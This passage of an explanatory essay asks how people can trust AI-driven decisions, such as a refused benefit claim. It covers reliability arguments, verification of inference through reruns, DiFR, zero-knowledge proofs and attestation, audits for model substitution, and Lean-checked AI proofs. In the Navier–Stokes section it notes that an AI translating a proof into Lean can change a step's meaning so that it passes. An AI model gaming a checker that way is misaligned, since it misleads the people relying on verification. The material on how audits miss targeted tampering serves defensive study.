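Durán considers this a serious challenge. He replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he proposes conditions under which users should suspend, revise or override their judgement that the system is reliable. On this account, one terrible mistake can reveal a gap in the evidence even if it barely changes the average. But someone has to discover the mistake first, and if nobody re-examines refused claims, wrong refusals will never count against the system.

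Reliability also leaves out part of what the claimant wants to know. Smart, James and colleagues argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people already tend to be reliabilists about machine learning without realising it, and they distinguish epistemic from moral justification. Reliabilism supports the correctness claim but gives little support to the grounds claim, since a score based on the claimant's postcode could still be accurate on average.

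It is also unclear what officials should do when they disagree with the system. The obvious reliabilist answer is to defer to whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers this answer for doctors and finds it insufficient at present. To apply it, the benefits agency would have to compare the system with this particular official on this kind of claim, which it may never have done. The official may also have learned something from speaking to the claimant that was never in her file.

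### The double-standard argument

Defenders of AI often point out that human decision-makers are opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. Nobody can trace the activity in a judge's brain that led to a sentence, and the judge's stated reasons may leave out a bias the judge hasn't noticed. On this view, people who accept ordinary reasons from a judge should not demand a complete account of the mechanism from a machine.

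This is a good reply to anyone who wants to follow every step of a computation, but it is less persuasive as a defence of relying on AI, because societies rarely rely on human judgement alone. In a trial, a lawyer can cross-examine a witness, ask what would have changed her mind and point out contradictions. Someone who loses a case can often appeal to a person who had no part in the first decision. Professionals have a reason to be careful because they may have to pay damages or may lose their licence if they are negligent. These arrangements help people expose mistakes in their own cases, even though they don't make a human mind transparent.

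US federal courts also screen expert testimony under Rule 702, which Durán describes as requiring methods that experts have verified, with known error rates. He adds that forensic experts have a safety net because courts consider other evidence, such as DNA. That safety net is weaker when there is no DNA and the case rests heavily on an algorithm's output.

Agencies can attach some of these safeguards to AI. They can offer appeals to officials, and legislators can make the agencies liable for mistakes. An appeal helps only if the official hearing it reviews the evidence afresh instead of deferring to the score. Cross-examination is harder to reproduce. A lawyer could test the system on altered versions of the file, but couldn't rely on a chatbot to explain accurately how another system had computed an earlier score.

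The double-standard argument is strongest where the human alternative has few safeguards. If nobody reviews a claims officer's decisions or records her mistakes, a well-tested AI system might be easier to hold to account than she is.

### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know how lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex London (2019) used cases like these to argue that demanding explanations can be misplaced in medicine. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski reconstruct his argument as an analogy between medicine and machine learning. Medical knowledge, like machine learning, is often opaque, light on theory and based on associations. Medical researchers deal with this by testing whether treatments work, especially in randomised trials, so on this argument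 AI developers could do the same.

In one trial of breast-cancer screening, researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their scans read either by two people or by one person with AI support. Early results showed similar cancer detection rates in the two groups and much less work for staff in the AI group. The researchers could establish this without explaining how the AI read a scan.

Ratti and Zuchowski consider the comparison a useful source of methods, but deny that developers can copy drug trials exactly. They point out that a drug helps only at certain doses, for certain patients and under certain conditions, and that clinical research discovers these limits gradually. Similarly, they want developers to specify who should use an AI system, on what data and for what purpose, so that a hospital can judge whether its own patients fall within the tested range. For example, a system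 that learned to diagnose COVID-19 from early symptoms could become less accurate as the virus mutated and the symptoms changed.

The comparison weakens when developers update a system, because the new version may behave differently from the one in the trial, whereas an approved drug remains the same molecule. Trials also need an outcome that researchers can measure. In cancer screening, doctors can investigate a suspicious scan and find out whether there is a tumour, but the claimant's risk score has no such outcome to check it against.

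Some writers have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice" if it means using less accurate systems. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reject this charge in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. One reason to agree with them is that a doctor who knows which features influenced a diagnosis may notice that a patient is unlike the people in the trial.

### Imaging black holes

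This problem is hard for astronomers because they cannot visit a black hole to check a picture of it. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but they collect so little of the signal that many different images fit the data, and algorithms have to fill the gaps. The telescope's 2021 observations produced an image only in 2025, so researchers are considering machine learning to speed up the work.

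Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers could trust an opaque algorithm under certain conditions. Its training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers should track the biases that their choices introduce. They should also test the algorithm on objects that other methods have already explored. If they use it beyond those objects, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

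Researchers can check a classifier's results without knowing how it works, as they did in a project using images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, which the researchers used to train a classifier. The classifier then flagged 2,487 possible new trails in the full archive, and the researchers confirmed 1,701 of them by further analysis. This check was necessary because they could not confirm almost a third of the flagged trails.

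The condition about independent methods is harder to meet. In 2023 the machine-learning method PRIMO produced a much sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. It had trained on 30,720 snapshots from physics simulations, which assumed a mass for the black hole based partly on the telescope's 2019 results. PRIMO then analysed the same 2017 observations behind those results. Agreement between the new image and the old one is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers shouldn't rely on details in PRIMO's image that are finer than the telescope could resolve.

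They are optimistic that similar arguments could justify trust in opaque methods in other sciences, but they treat decisions about people differently. A biased picture of a black hole is unlikely to harm anyone. They see good reasons to prefer an interpretable model to COMPAS, a system that US courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Opacity makes it hard to tell whether a decision was fair, and defendants may have a right to know the reasons for it.

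### What an outsider needs

Reliabilism allows a belief to be justified by facts that the believer cannot see. Beddor points out that two people could have the same experiences and yet only one be justified, because only one is using a reliable process. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to check a decision. The claimant needs evidence that the chain is reliable, and its reliability is of little use to her if only the supplier can confirm it.

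Under computational reliabilism, she therefore needs to know less about the inside of the model and more about how people tested it. She would want to know whether the tests included handwritten letters like her consultant's, whether they used the version that handled her claim, and how the testers established the right answers. She would also want to know who ran the tests and whether anyone outside the agency and its suppliers had repeated them. Even if all this satisfied her, she would know only how likely the chain was to be right about claims like hers, and someone would still have to look at her case to find out whether it was right about her.

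## Can a decision be rerun, or its computation proved?

The claimant could first ask the agency to run her file again. If the chain returned a different decision, the repeatability claim would be false. A rerun might also expose tampering, because the system would return its original risk score instead of the one somebody had typed in. But a mismatch means little if the systems vary from run to run, as language models often do.

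### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one token. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest logit and should therefore produce the same text every time.

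*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

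Results vary between runs mainly because servers process requests from many users in batches. The software divides up the additions in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size, and the size depends on how busy the server is. The claimant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment, even though nothing from their files entered hers. Many engineers had blamed the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large models, assuming that because a GPU performs many additions at once, their order depended on which part of the chip finished first. But a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same answer each time.

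Thinking Machines tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 texts and "New York City" in the other eight. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the texts could differ more after that point.

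The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the fix slows the software. In a separate test on one GPU with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the fix, and 42 seconds with the fix and one improved component. The engineers had not tried hard to optimise it, so the slowdown may shrink.

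Both statements about Feynman's birthplace are true, so the variation did no harm. It would matter more if "approved" and "refused" had almost equal logits in the claimant's draft decision. The fix would give her the same result on every run, but that result would depend on a rounding rule because the two outcomes would still be nearly tied.

### What the agency has to record

An exact rerun also requires the original hardware and software. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe most of the details that determine a model's output, and for each system in the chain the agency would need to keep:

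- the model's architecture and weights, and the numerical precision at which it ran;
- the complete input, including any hidden instructions and the template that the software wraps around a prompt;
- the temperature and any limits on which tokens the software could choose;
- the seed, which is the number from which the software generates its "random" draws, and the method it uses to turn those draws into tokens;
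- the type of GPU, the way the work was divided among GPUs, and the version of the software.

Some suppliers would have to keep more records to make a rerun possible. To save time, they have a small model propose several tokens, which a larger model accepts or rejects. Replaying such a run requires a record of which tokens the larger model accepted. In "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token to only some of their parts, other people's tokens in the same batch can affect which parts handle one person's tokens.

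These records are useless if nobody still has the model. An agency that rents its drafting system through an online service may not hold the weights, so its contract would have to require the supplier to keep old versions as long as claimants can appeal.

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built on exact reruns. The service publishes each result in encrypted form and opens a challenge period, during which a rerun can expose a false result. The intended uses include insurance claims and automated trading. The scheme deters cheating only if somebody has the means and a reason to challenge results before the period ends. A trader with money at stake has both, but a benefit claimant would probably need an advocate or a public body to challenge a result for her.

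### Replaying a decision with the same random numbers

An exact match would be too strict a test for a supplier that runs the same model on several kinds of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far an output differs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced. Their method, Token-DiFR, also works above temperature zero, provided the checker knows the seed.

It exploits the way most current software makes its random choices. The software draws a random number for each token, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's logit:

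total = logit + temperature × random number

It then picks the token with the highest total. The checker uses the same seed and so gets the same random numbers. Any disagreement about the next token must come from the logits. The DiFR score for a token is the gap between two totals, both computed by the checker:

score = total of the checker's token − total of the provider's token

Suppose the drafting system has written "The claim is" at temperature 1, and the checker calculates these totals for the next word:

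| Next word | Logit | Random number | Total | DiFR score if the provider's text has this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refused | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| approved | 4.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| deferred | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

The checker's copy outputs "refused". If the provider's text has "approved" instead, rounding could explain the difference, because the gap is only 0.1. Rounding is very unlikely to explain "deferred".

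The checker feeds the provider's finished text through the model and scores each token given the ones before it. It does this instead of writing a new letter and comparing the two, because one different word early on would change everything after it. Scoring is also faster, since the model can process all the tokens together. The checker caps very large scores, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs on acceptable hardware.

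The researchers tested the method on three open models, changing one setting at a time. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is an area under the curve, here the probability that output from the altered setup scores higher than output from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change to the setup | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
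|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 0.9776 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens compressed to 8 bits | 0.8317 | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

Compressing a model's weights makes it cheaper to run but can make its output worse, so providers have a reason to do it without telling users. The small temperature change was hard to detect because the checker allowed for differences between several types of GPU. When the checker used the same GPU type and software as the provider, it could detect that change from a few thousand tokens.

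The method needs so many tokens because an altered model usually picks the same token as the original, often more than 95% of the time. In the benefit chain, a two-page refusal letter might be long enough to show that the supplier had heavily compressed the drafting model, but a risk score of 70 is only a token or two. The gap would be large if an official had replaced the score with a number that the model would almost never give, but a change from 68 to 70 might look like rounding.

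A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs much less text. The provider records a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it runs, and the checker compares this with the activity in its own copy of the model. The method detected 4-bit compression of the model from two tokens. However, it cannot show that the model generated the text, because a provider could write any text, run it through the right model and hand over matching fingerprints.

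Both methods require the checker to have the model's weights. A supplier can use these methods to find its own bugs, and outsiders can use them on open models. The claimant could use them on a closed model only if the supplier gave the weights to an auditor she trusted.

### Are providers running the models they advertise?

Users of online AI services send a request to a named model and get text back, with nothing to show which model wrote it. According to *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses that receive customers' requests) advertised as serving Meta's Llama models. They compared samples of text from each endpoint with samples from a trusted copy of the model. The outputs of 11 endpoints were statistically incompatible with the weights Meta had released.

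Bruckner's own method is cheaper. It helps identify a model from its answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", because language models don't answer these randomly and each has its own biases. Bruckner collected 326,047 responses from 165 models for $34.44. Among 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, 10 pairs gave answers that differed more than expected from a single model. The test could not distinguish one company's flagship model from an open Qwen model. But at the threshold where its two error rates were equal, it wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors.

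A mismatch does not prove that a provider is cheating. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues replayed about 500,000 tokens from each of five services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's output was close to that of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit compression it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template with older hidden instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. Karvonen's team treats the scores as evidence of a different setup, not necessarily of a worse model.

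Providers also make mistakes that they don't notice. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had stopped its software from choosing the most likely tokens, so some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The bug went undetected for weeks. In the benefit chain, a similar bug could affect a batch of refusals without any change to the model's name or weights.

These audits test a service in general, so they can't show which model handled one claimant's file on one day. A dishonest provider may also treat auditors better than other customers. For example, anyone with the weights can check an open model at temperature zero without knowing the seed, but a provider could run the real model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others.

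### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check an individual run without seeing the model's weights, because it shows that a computation took place as stated but reveals nothing about the secret data in it. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) and *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describe systems that do this for AI models. The details vary, but the procedure is roughly as follows.

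1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the weights, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes them. If the supplier later used different weights, they would not match it.
2. The supplier turns the model's computation into equations. Most of a model consists of multiplication and addition, which are easy to express this way. The cryptography works only with whole numbers, so the software replaces each decimal with a whole number and a scale factor. For other functions it uses tables of precomputed values.
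3. The supplier runs the model on the customer's input and computes a proof that the secret weights and all the intermediate results satisfy the equations.
4. The customer checks the proof against the published commitment, the input and the output.

Many of these systems use the sumcheck protocol, which can make the check far shorter than the computation. It lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a long sum has a certain total. For example, the function h(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy has the values 1, 1, 3 and 6 when x and y are each 0 or 1, so the total is 11.

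The prover claims a total of 11 and sends the formula 2 + 7x for h(x, 0) + h(x, 1). The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they sum to 11. It then picks a random value for x, say 5, for which the formula gives 37. The prover now has to show that h(5, 0) and h(5, 1) sum to 37, so it sends the formula for h(5, y), which is 11 + 15y. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 11 and 26, which sum to 37. Finally, it picks a random value for y, say 4, and confirms that the formula and h(5, 4) both give 71.

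A prover who claimed that the total was 12 would have to send a false formula, such as 2 + 8x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so this formula matches the true one only at x = 0. At x = 5 it gives 42 instead of 37, so the prover has to defend another false number in the next round and will almost certainly fail by the end. Real systems draw the random values from an enormous range, so a false formula is extremely unlikely to match the true one at the value drawn. Each new variable doubles the number of terms in the sum but adds only one round, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

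To check a whole model, the verifier starts with the output and works back to the input one layer at a time. At the end it needs a value that depends on the secret weights. The commitment lets the prover reveal that one value and prove that it comes from the weights fixed at the start.

The verifier still has to assume that the equations represent the model correctly. Chen and colleagues also use a scheme that starts from a secret number, and anyone who knew that number could forge proofs. A group of people generate it jointly, and it stays secret as long as at least one of them is honest. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) avoids this step, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the cryptography it uses instead.

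### How long a proof takes

Proving is slow, but verification is usually quick. Karvonen and colleagues cite times for ZKTorch and an older system, zkLLM. Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT on a machine with 192 processor cores. The rows differ in hardware and in how much work each time covers.

| System | Model | What the time covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | Llama-2-7B | One token | About 2,646 seconds |
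| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | One pass through the model, after 986 seconds to generate commitments | 803 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 147.7 seconds |
| NanoZK | Small test model | One block of layers | 94.2 seconds |
| NanoZK (projected) | GPT-2 Small | One pass, proving 12 blocks in turn on a GPU | About 14 minutes |

The times per token and per pass are not directly comparable, because a single pass can process many tokens of a finished text. The clearest comparison is for zkGPT, where the same machine took 94.55 milliseconds to generate the response and about 1,560 times as long to prove it.

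Recent improvements come mainly from dividing up the work. Sanjaya and colleagues split the computation into parts and proved them in parallel, using shared commitments to ensure that each part's output was the next part's input. Their proofs for GPT-2 were up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT's. Wang projects that 12 GPUs working together could cut the 14 minutes to about two, but has not measured this.

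GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has about 124 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as Llama-2-13B. None of the models measured here comes close in size to the leading models of 2026. The delay would matter less to a benefits agency than to a chatbot company, since a claimant who has waited weeks for a decision can wait another quarter of an hour for a proof. Proving a small model might already be practical. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* calculates from published timings that proving a small neural network took about 75 times as long as running it. If the risk score comes from a model of that kind, the agency could perhaps prove the score, even though proving the letter would be impractical.

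Suppliers may also have to change the model slightly to make proofs possible. The tables and whole numbers only approximate the original arithmetic, and whole-number arithmetic is inefficient on GPUs designed for decimals. Wang found almost no loss of accuracy from the tables, but a proof about the approximate model is evidence about the claimant's score only if the approximate model produced that score.

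### Cheaper evidence of execution

A supplier can avoid most of this extra computation by proving only some of its work. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor send ordinary-looking requests and demand proofs for a random selection. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the test catches only 1% of the dishonest answers but never accuses an honest provider. Each audit then has a one in a thousand chance of catching the cheating provider. After about 3,000 audits, the chance of catching it at least once is 95%. A large service might handle billions of requests a day, so the proofs would add very little computation per request.

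Checking a random sample of results can catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model, because the company has to do so often to save much money. It is unlikely to catch someone who alters a single score. If an official changed one result out of a million, an auditor who checked 3,000 at random would have only a 0.3% chance of catching it, even with a perfect test.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) check part of each computation instead. A neural network is made of layers of units, and each unit computes its value from a weighted sum of values in the previous layer. The supplier commits to the values of all the units. The customer picks a random unit in the last layer, asks for its value and the values that fed into it, and recalculates it with the model's real weights. The customer then repeats the check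 on one of the units that fed into it, and so on back to the input.

Checking isolated units would be simpler, but the researchers found that two models' values typically differ only in the later layers, so a random check that landed on an early unit would often miss a substitution. A path from output to input always passes through the later layers and ends at the customer's actual input. The supplier needs milliseconds to produce this evidence, compared with minutes for a full proof. In tests with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method always detected a model that behaved very differently from the correct one. Several attempts to forge a convincing set of values failed, though a cleverer forgery might still succeed. The supplier also has to reveal some of the model's values, which a full zero-knowledge proof would hide.

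The same researchers describe a procedure for two competing servers, at least one of which is honest. If their results differ, the servers compare their work halfway through the computation, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. About 20 comparisons narrow a dispute over a million steps to a single step, and the customer only has to check that step.

Hardware attestation replaces most of the mathematics with a special chip. The chip runs the program in a protected area, takes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. An outsider can compare the fingerprint with that of the approved program. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 GPU, which makes attestation far more practical than a full proof for a large model. Lecture slides from Aalto University (2026) summarise the weakness of attestation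 as "garbage in, attested garbage out". The signed fingerprint is also of little use to outsiders until somebody has inspected the code.

Each method asks the checker to trust something different:

| Method | What the checker has to trust | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | The agency's records and the checker's copy of the model | A false record of the input |
| Token-DiFR | The copy of the model and the seed | Small changes in short outputs |
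| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the translation of the model into equations | Anything that happened before or after the proved computation |
| Proofs for random requests | That the provider can't recognise the auditor | Rare or targeted tampering |
| Random paths | Experiments on how models differ internally | A subtle change or a new kind of forgery |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's maker and whoever inspected the code | Sophisticated physical attacks, which noze reports are outside the protection Nvidia promises for the H100 |

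The claimant might be best served if a regulator kept the commitment to the version it had approved, and each decision came with evidence from the agency that this version had run. She would then not have to rely on the agency's word about which model it used.

### The charge of false abstraction

Paris and colleagues object to this whole line of research. To make a governance problem checkable by computer, researchers have to replace it with a simplified version. Paris and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind these simplifications go largely unexamined and lead to systematic fallacies. In their view, dishonest companies can exploit the resulting loopholes, and the public ends up trusting a process that doesn't deserve it.

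Examples in the technical papers support this concern. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one for everyone else. A valid proof of the audited run would not show which model the provider used in other runs. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. That assumption is reasonable for a company cutting its computing costs, but not for an agency that wants to refuse a few particular people.

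The researchers can reply that they state these assumptions openly. Wang, for instance, explicitly excludes poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model. This is a good answer to the charge that the proofs are defective, since a proof can be sound within its stated limits, but it does less to answer the charge of misplaced trust. A claimant who sees "verified" on her refusal is unlikely to look up the threat model, and an official may have no reason to point her to it. Paris and colleagues would keep verification, but they want researchers to work with other disciplines and combine technical checks with non-technical ones.

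### A valid proof of a wrong decision

Even a perfect proof that a computation was executed as claimed does not show that the resulting decision was correct. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes also attaching to an AI system's important actions a proof that they satisfied a formal rule. But it acknowledges that such a proof cannot show that the rule itself meets legal, ethical or safety requirements.

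No check on execution would expose the claimant's misread walking distance. The extraction system did produce 200 metres from the letter, and the scoring system did compute her score from the figure it received, so a proof for each system would be valid. Together the proofs would still rule out a substituted model or a score altered by hand.

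## When can an answer be checked without knowing how it was found?

Proofs of execution don't establish whether an answer is correct. For some questions, though, people can confirm the answer directly without knowing anything about the system that produced it.

### Certificates

Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes seconds. The check is the same whether the factors came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess. The factors are a certificate that 8,633 is not prime. A certificate is extra output that lets anyone confirm an answer without redoing or understanding the search.

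In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk about the number 2⁶⁷ − 1. According to a well-known story, he worked out its 21 digits on a blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same result, and sat down without having said a word. Finding the two factors had reportedly taken him "three years of Sundays", but his audience could check the result in minutes.

Proving that no solution exists is often harder than checking a solution, because a search can miss a solution that exists. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two enemies share a table. If a program finds a seating plan, the host can check it. If the program reports that no plan exists, it can prove this by listing an odd number of guests who form a ring in which each is an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between tables, which would put the last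 guest at the same table as the first, who is also an enemy. Such a ring exists whenever no seating plan is possible.

Computer scientists call a program that supplies evidence like this a certifying algorithm. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues recommend pairing such programs with a checker simple enough for people to be sure it is correct. Two of them had developed LEDA, a library of algorithms, and learned the value of such evidence from a bug. An early LEDA program for testing whether a network could be drawn without any lines crossing wrongly answered no for some networks.

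A certificate, unlike a good track record, is evidence about one particular answer. Even a program that is usually wrong is safe to use if a sound checker rejects its bad answers. Certificates are also a clear counterexample to premise 3 of the belief argument, because the host can't follow the program and has no answer key but can still be certain that the answer is right.

### How a proof assistant works

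Few claims have a certificate as short as a pair of factors. In mathematics, the usual certificate is a proof, but long proofs are hard to check. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" because no researcher can personally verify every result. Programs called proof assistants can check proofs instead. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

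1. Someone writes the statement of a theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof in the same language, with help from any other software.
3. Lean expands this into an object that spells out every step.
4. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks each step against a fixed set of rules.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Its kernel therefore checks a proof roughly the way a spreadsheet checks that a cell reserved for dates contains a date.

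Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe Lean's design, in their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, so only the kernel has to be right. If an AI invents a step that doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof. A proof that passes can therefore be accepted even if nobody understands or trusts its source.

Formal proofs used to take much more work to write. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied heavily on computer calculations, and after years of work the referees were only 99% certain that it was correct. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the formal proof that followed took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's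 Last Theorem in 11 days.

### AI-written proofs in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can, at least when a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, found the proof in about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean.

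Anyone can check OpenAI's Lean proof, so people don't have to take the company's word for the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. This is possible even though outsiders can't examine the model and nobody is going to read all the messages. Quanta Magazine reported that the formal check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers, came with even less explanation. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic who had worked with its model Claude, published a four-page note and the Lean code. There was no paper, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The code was 17 million lines long. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified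 the proof on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and produced the same proof file.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

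Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker took about 28 minutes to check the proof on a large computer, and this did not require anyone to understand the argument.

The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, written by an internal AI model, have been checked less completely. The company withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two took from it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, reports that around 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code; none of the three withdrawn papers did.

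A paper that comes with Lean code may still have an unchecked main theorem. Xena examined 290 of OpenAI's theorems that had code and found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a hurried reader might assume that the kernel had checked the main result.

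A valid Lean proof also does not show that the accompanying prose is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal proof does not correspond to its written one. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, so it can change the meaning of a step to make it pass. If the paper is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but checking it gives no assurance about the written argument. An agency could have the same problem if it formally proved that a refusal followed from the rules and then had another system write the letter explaining the refusal.

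### Proofs about software

A proof assistant can also check claims about what a program will do. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a partner, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after patching bugs it had found. Experts had previously needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel, seL4.

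The proofs cover only part of what would make these libraries secure. For the library written for RISC-V chips, which follow an open processor design, they show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That covers far more inputs than anyone could test one by one, but it leaves out larger inputs and programs that run several threads at once, and a library that never crashes can still compute the wrong answer.

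de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a more ambitious case. A general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library written in the language C, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this treatment because its basic requirement is short: decompressing a file must give back the original. The proof is about the Lean version, so it guarantees nothing to people who run the C version.

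### The checker, the compiler and the hardware

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. The disproof was invalid, but both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, and the disproof used that part to hold an expression that a week-old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report that isolated the kernel bug.

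*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) used the episode to question the value of second checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. But an AI system at OpenAI later found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is useful to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's.

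Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, used Claude to write con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof assumes that set theory is consistent and relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. Con-leche also depends on a compiler to translate its source code into instructions for a processor.

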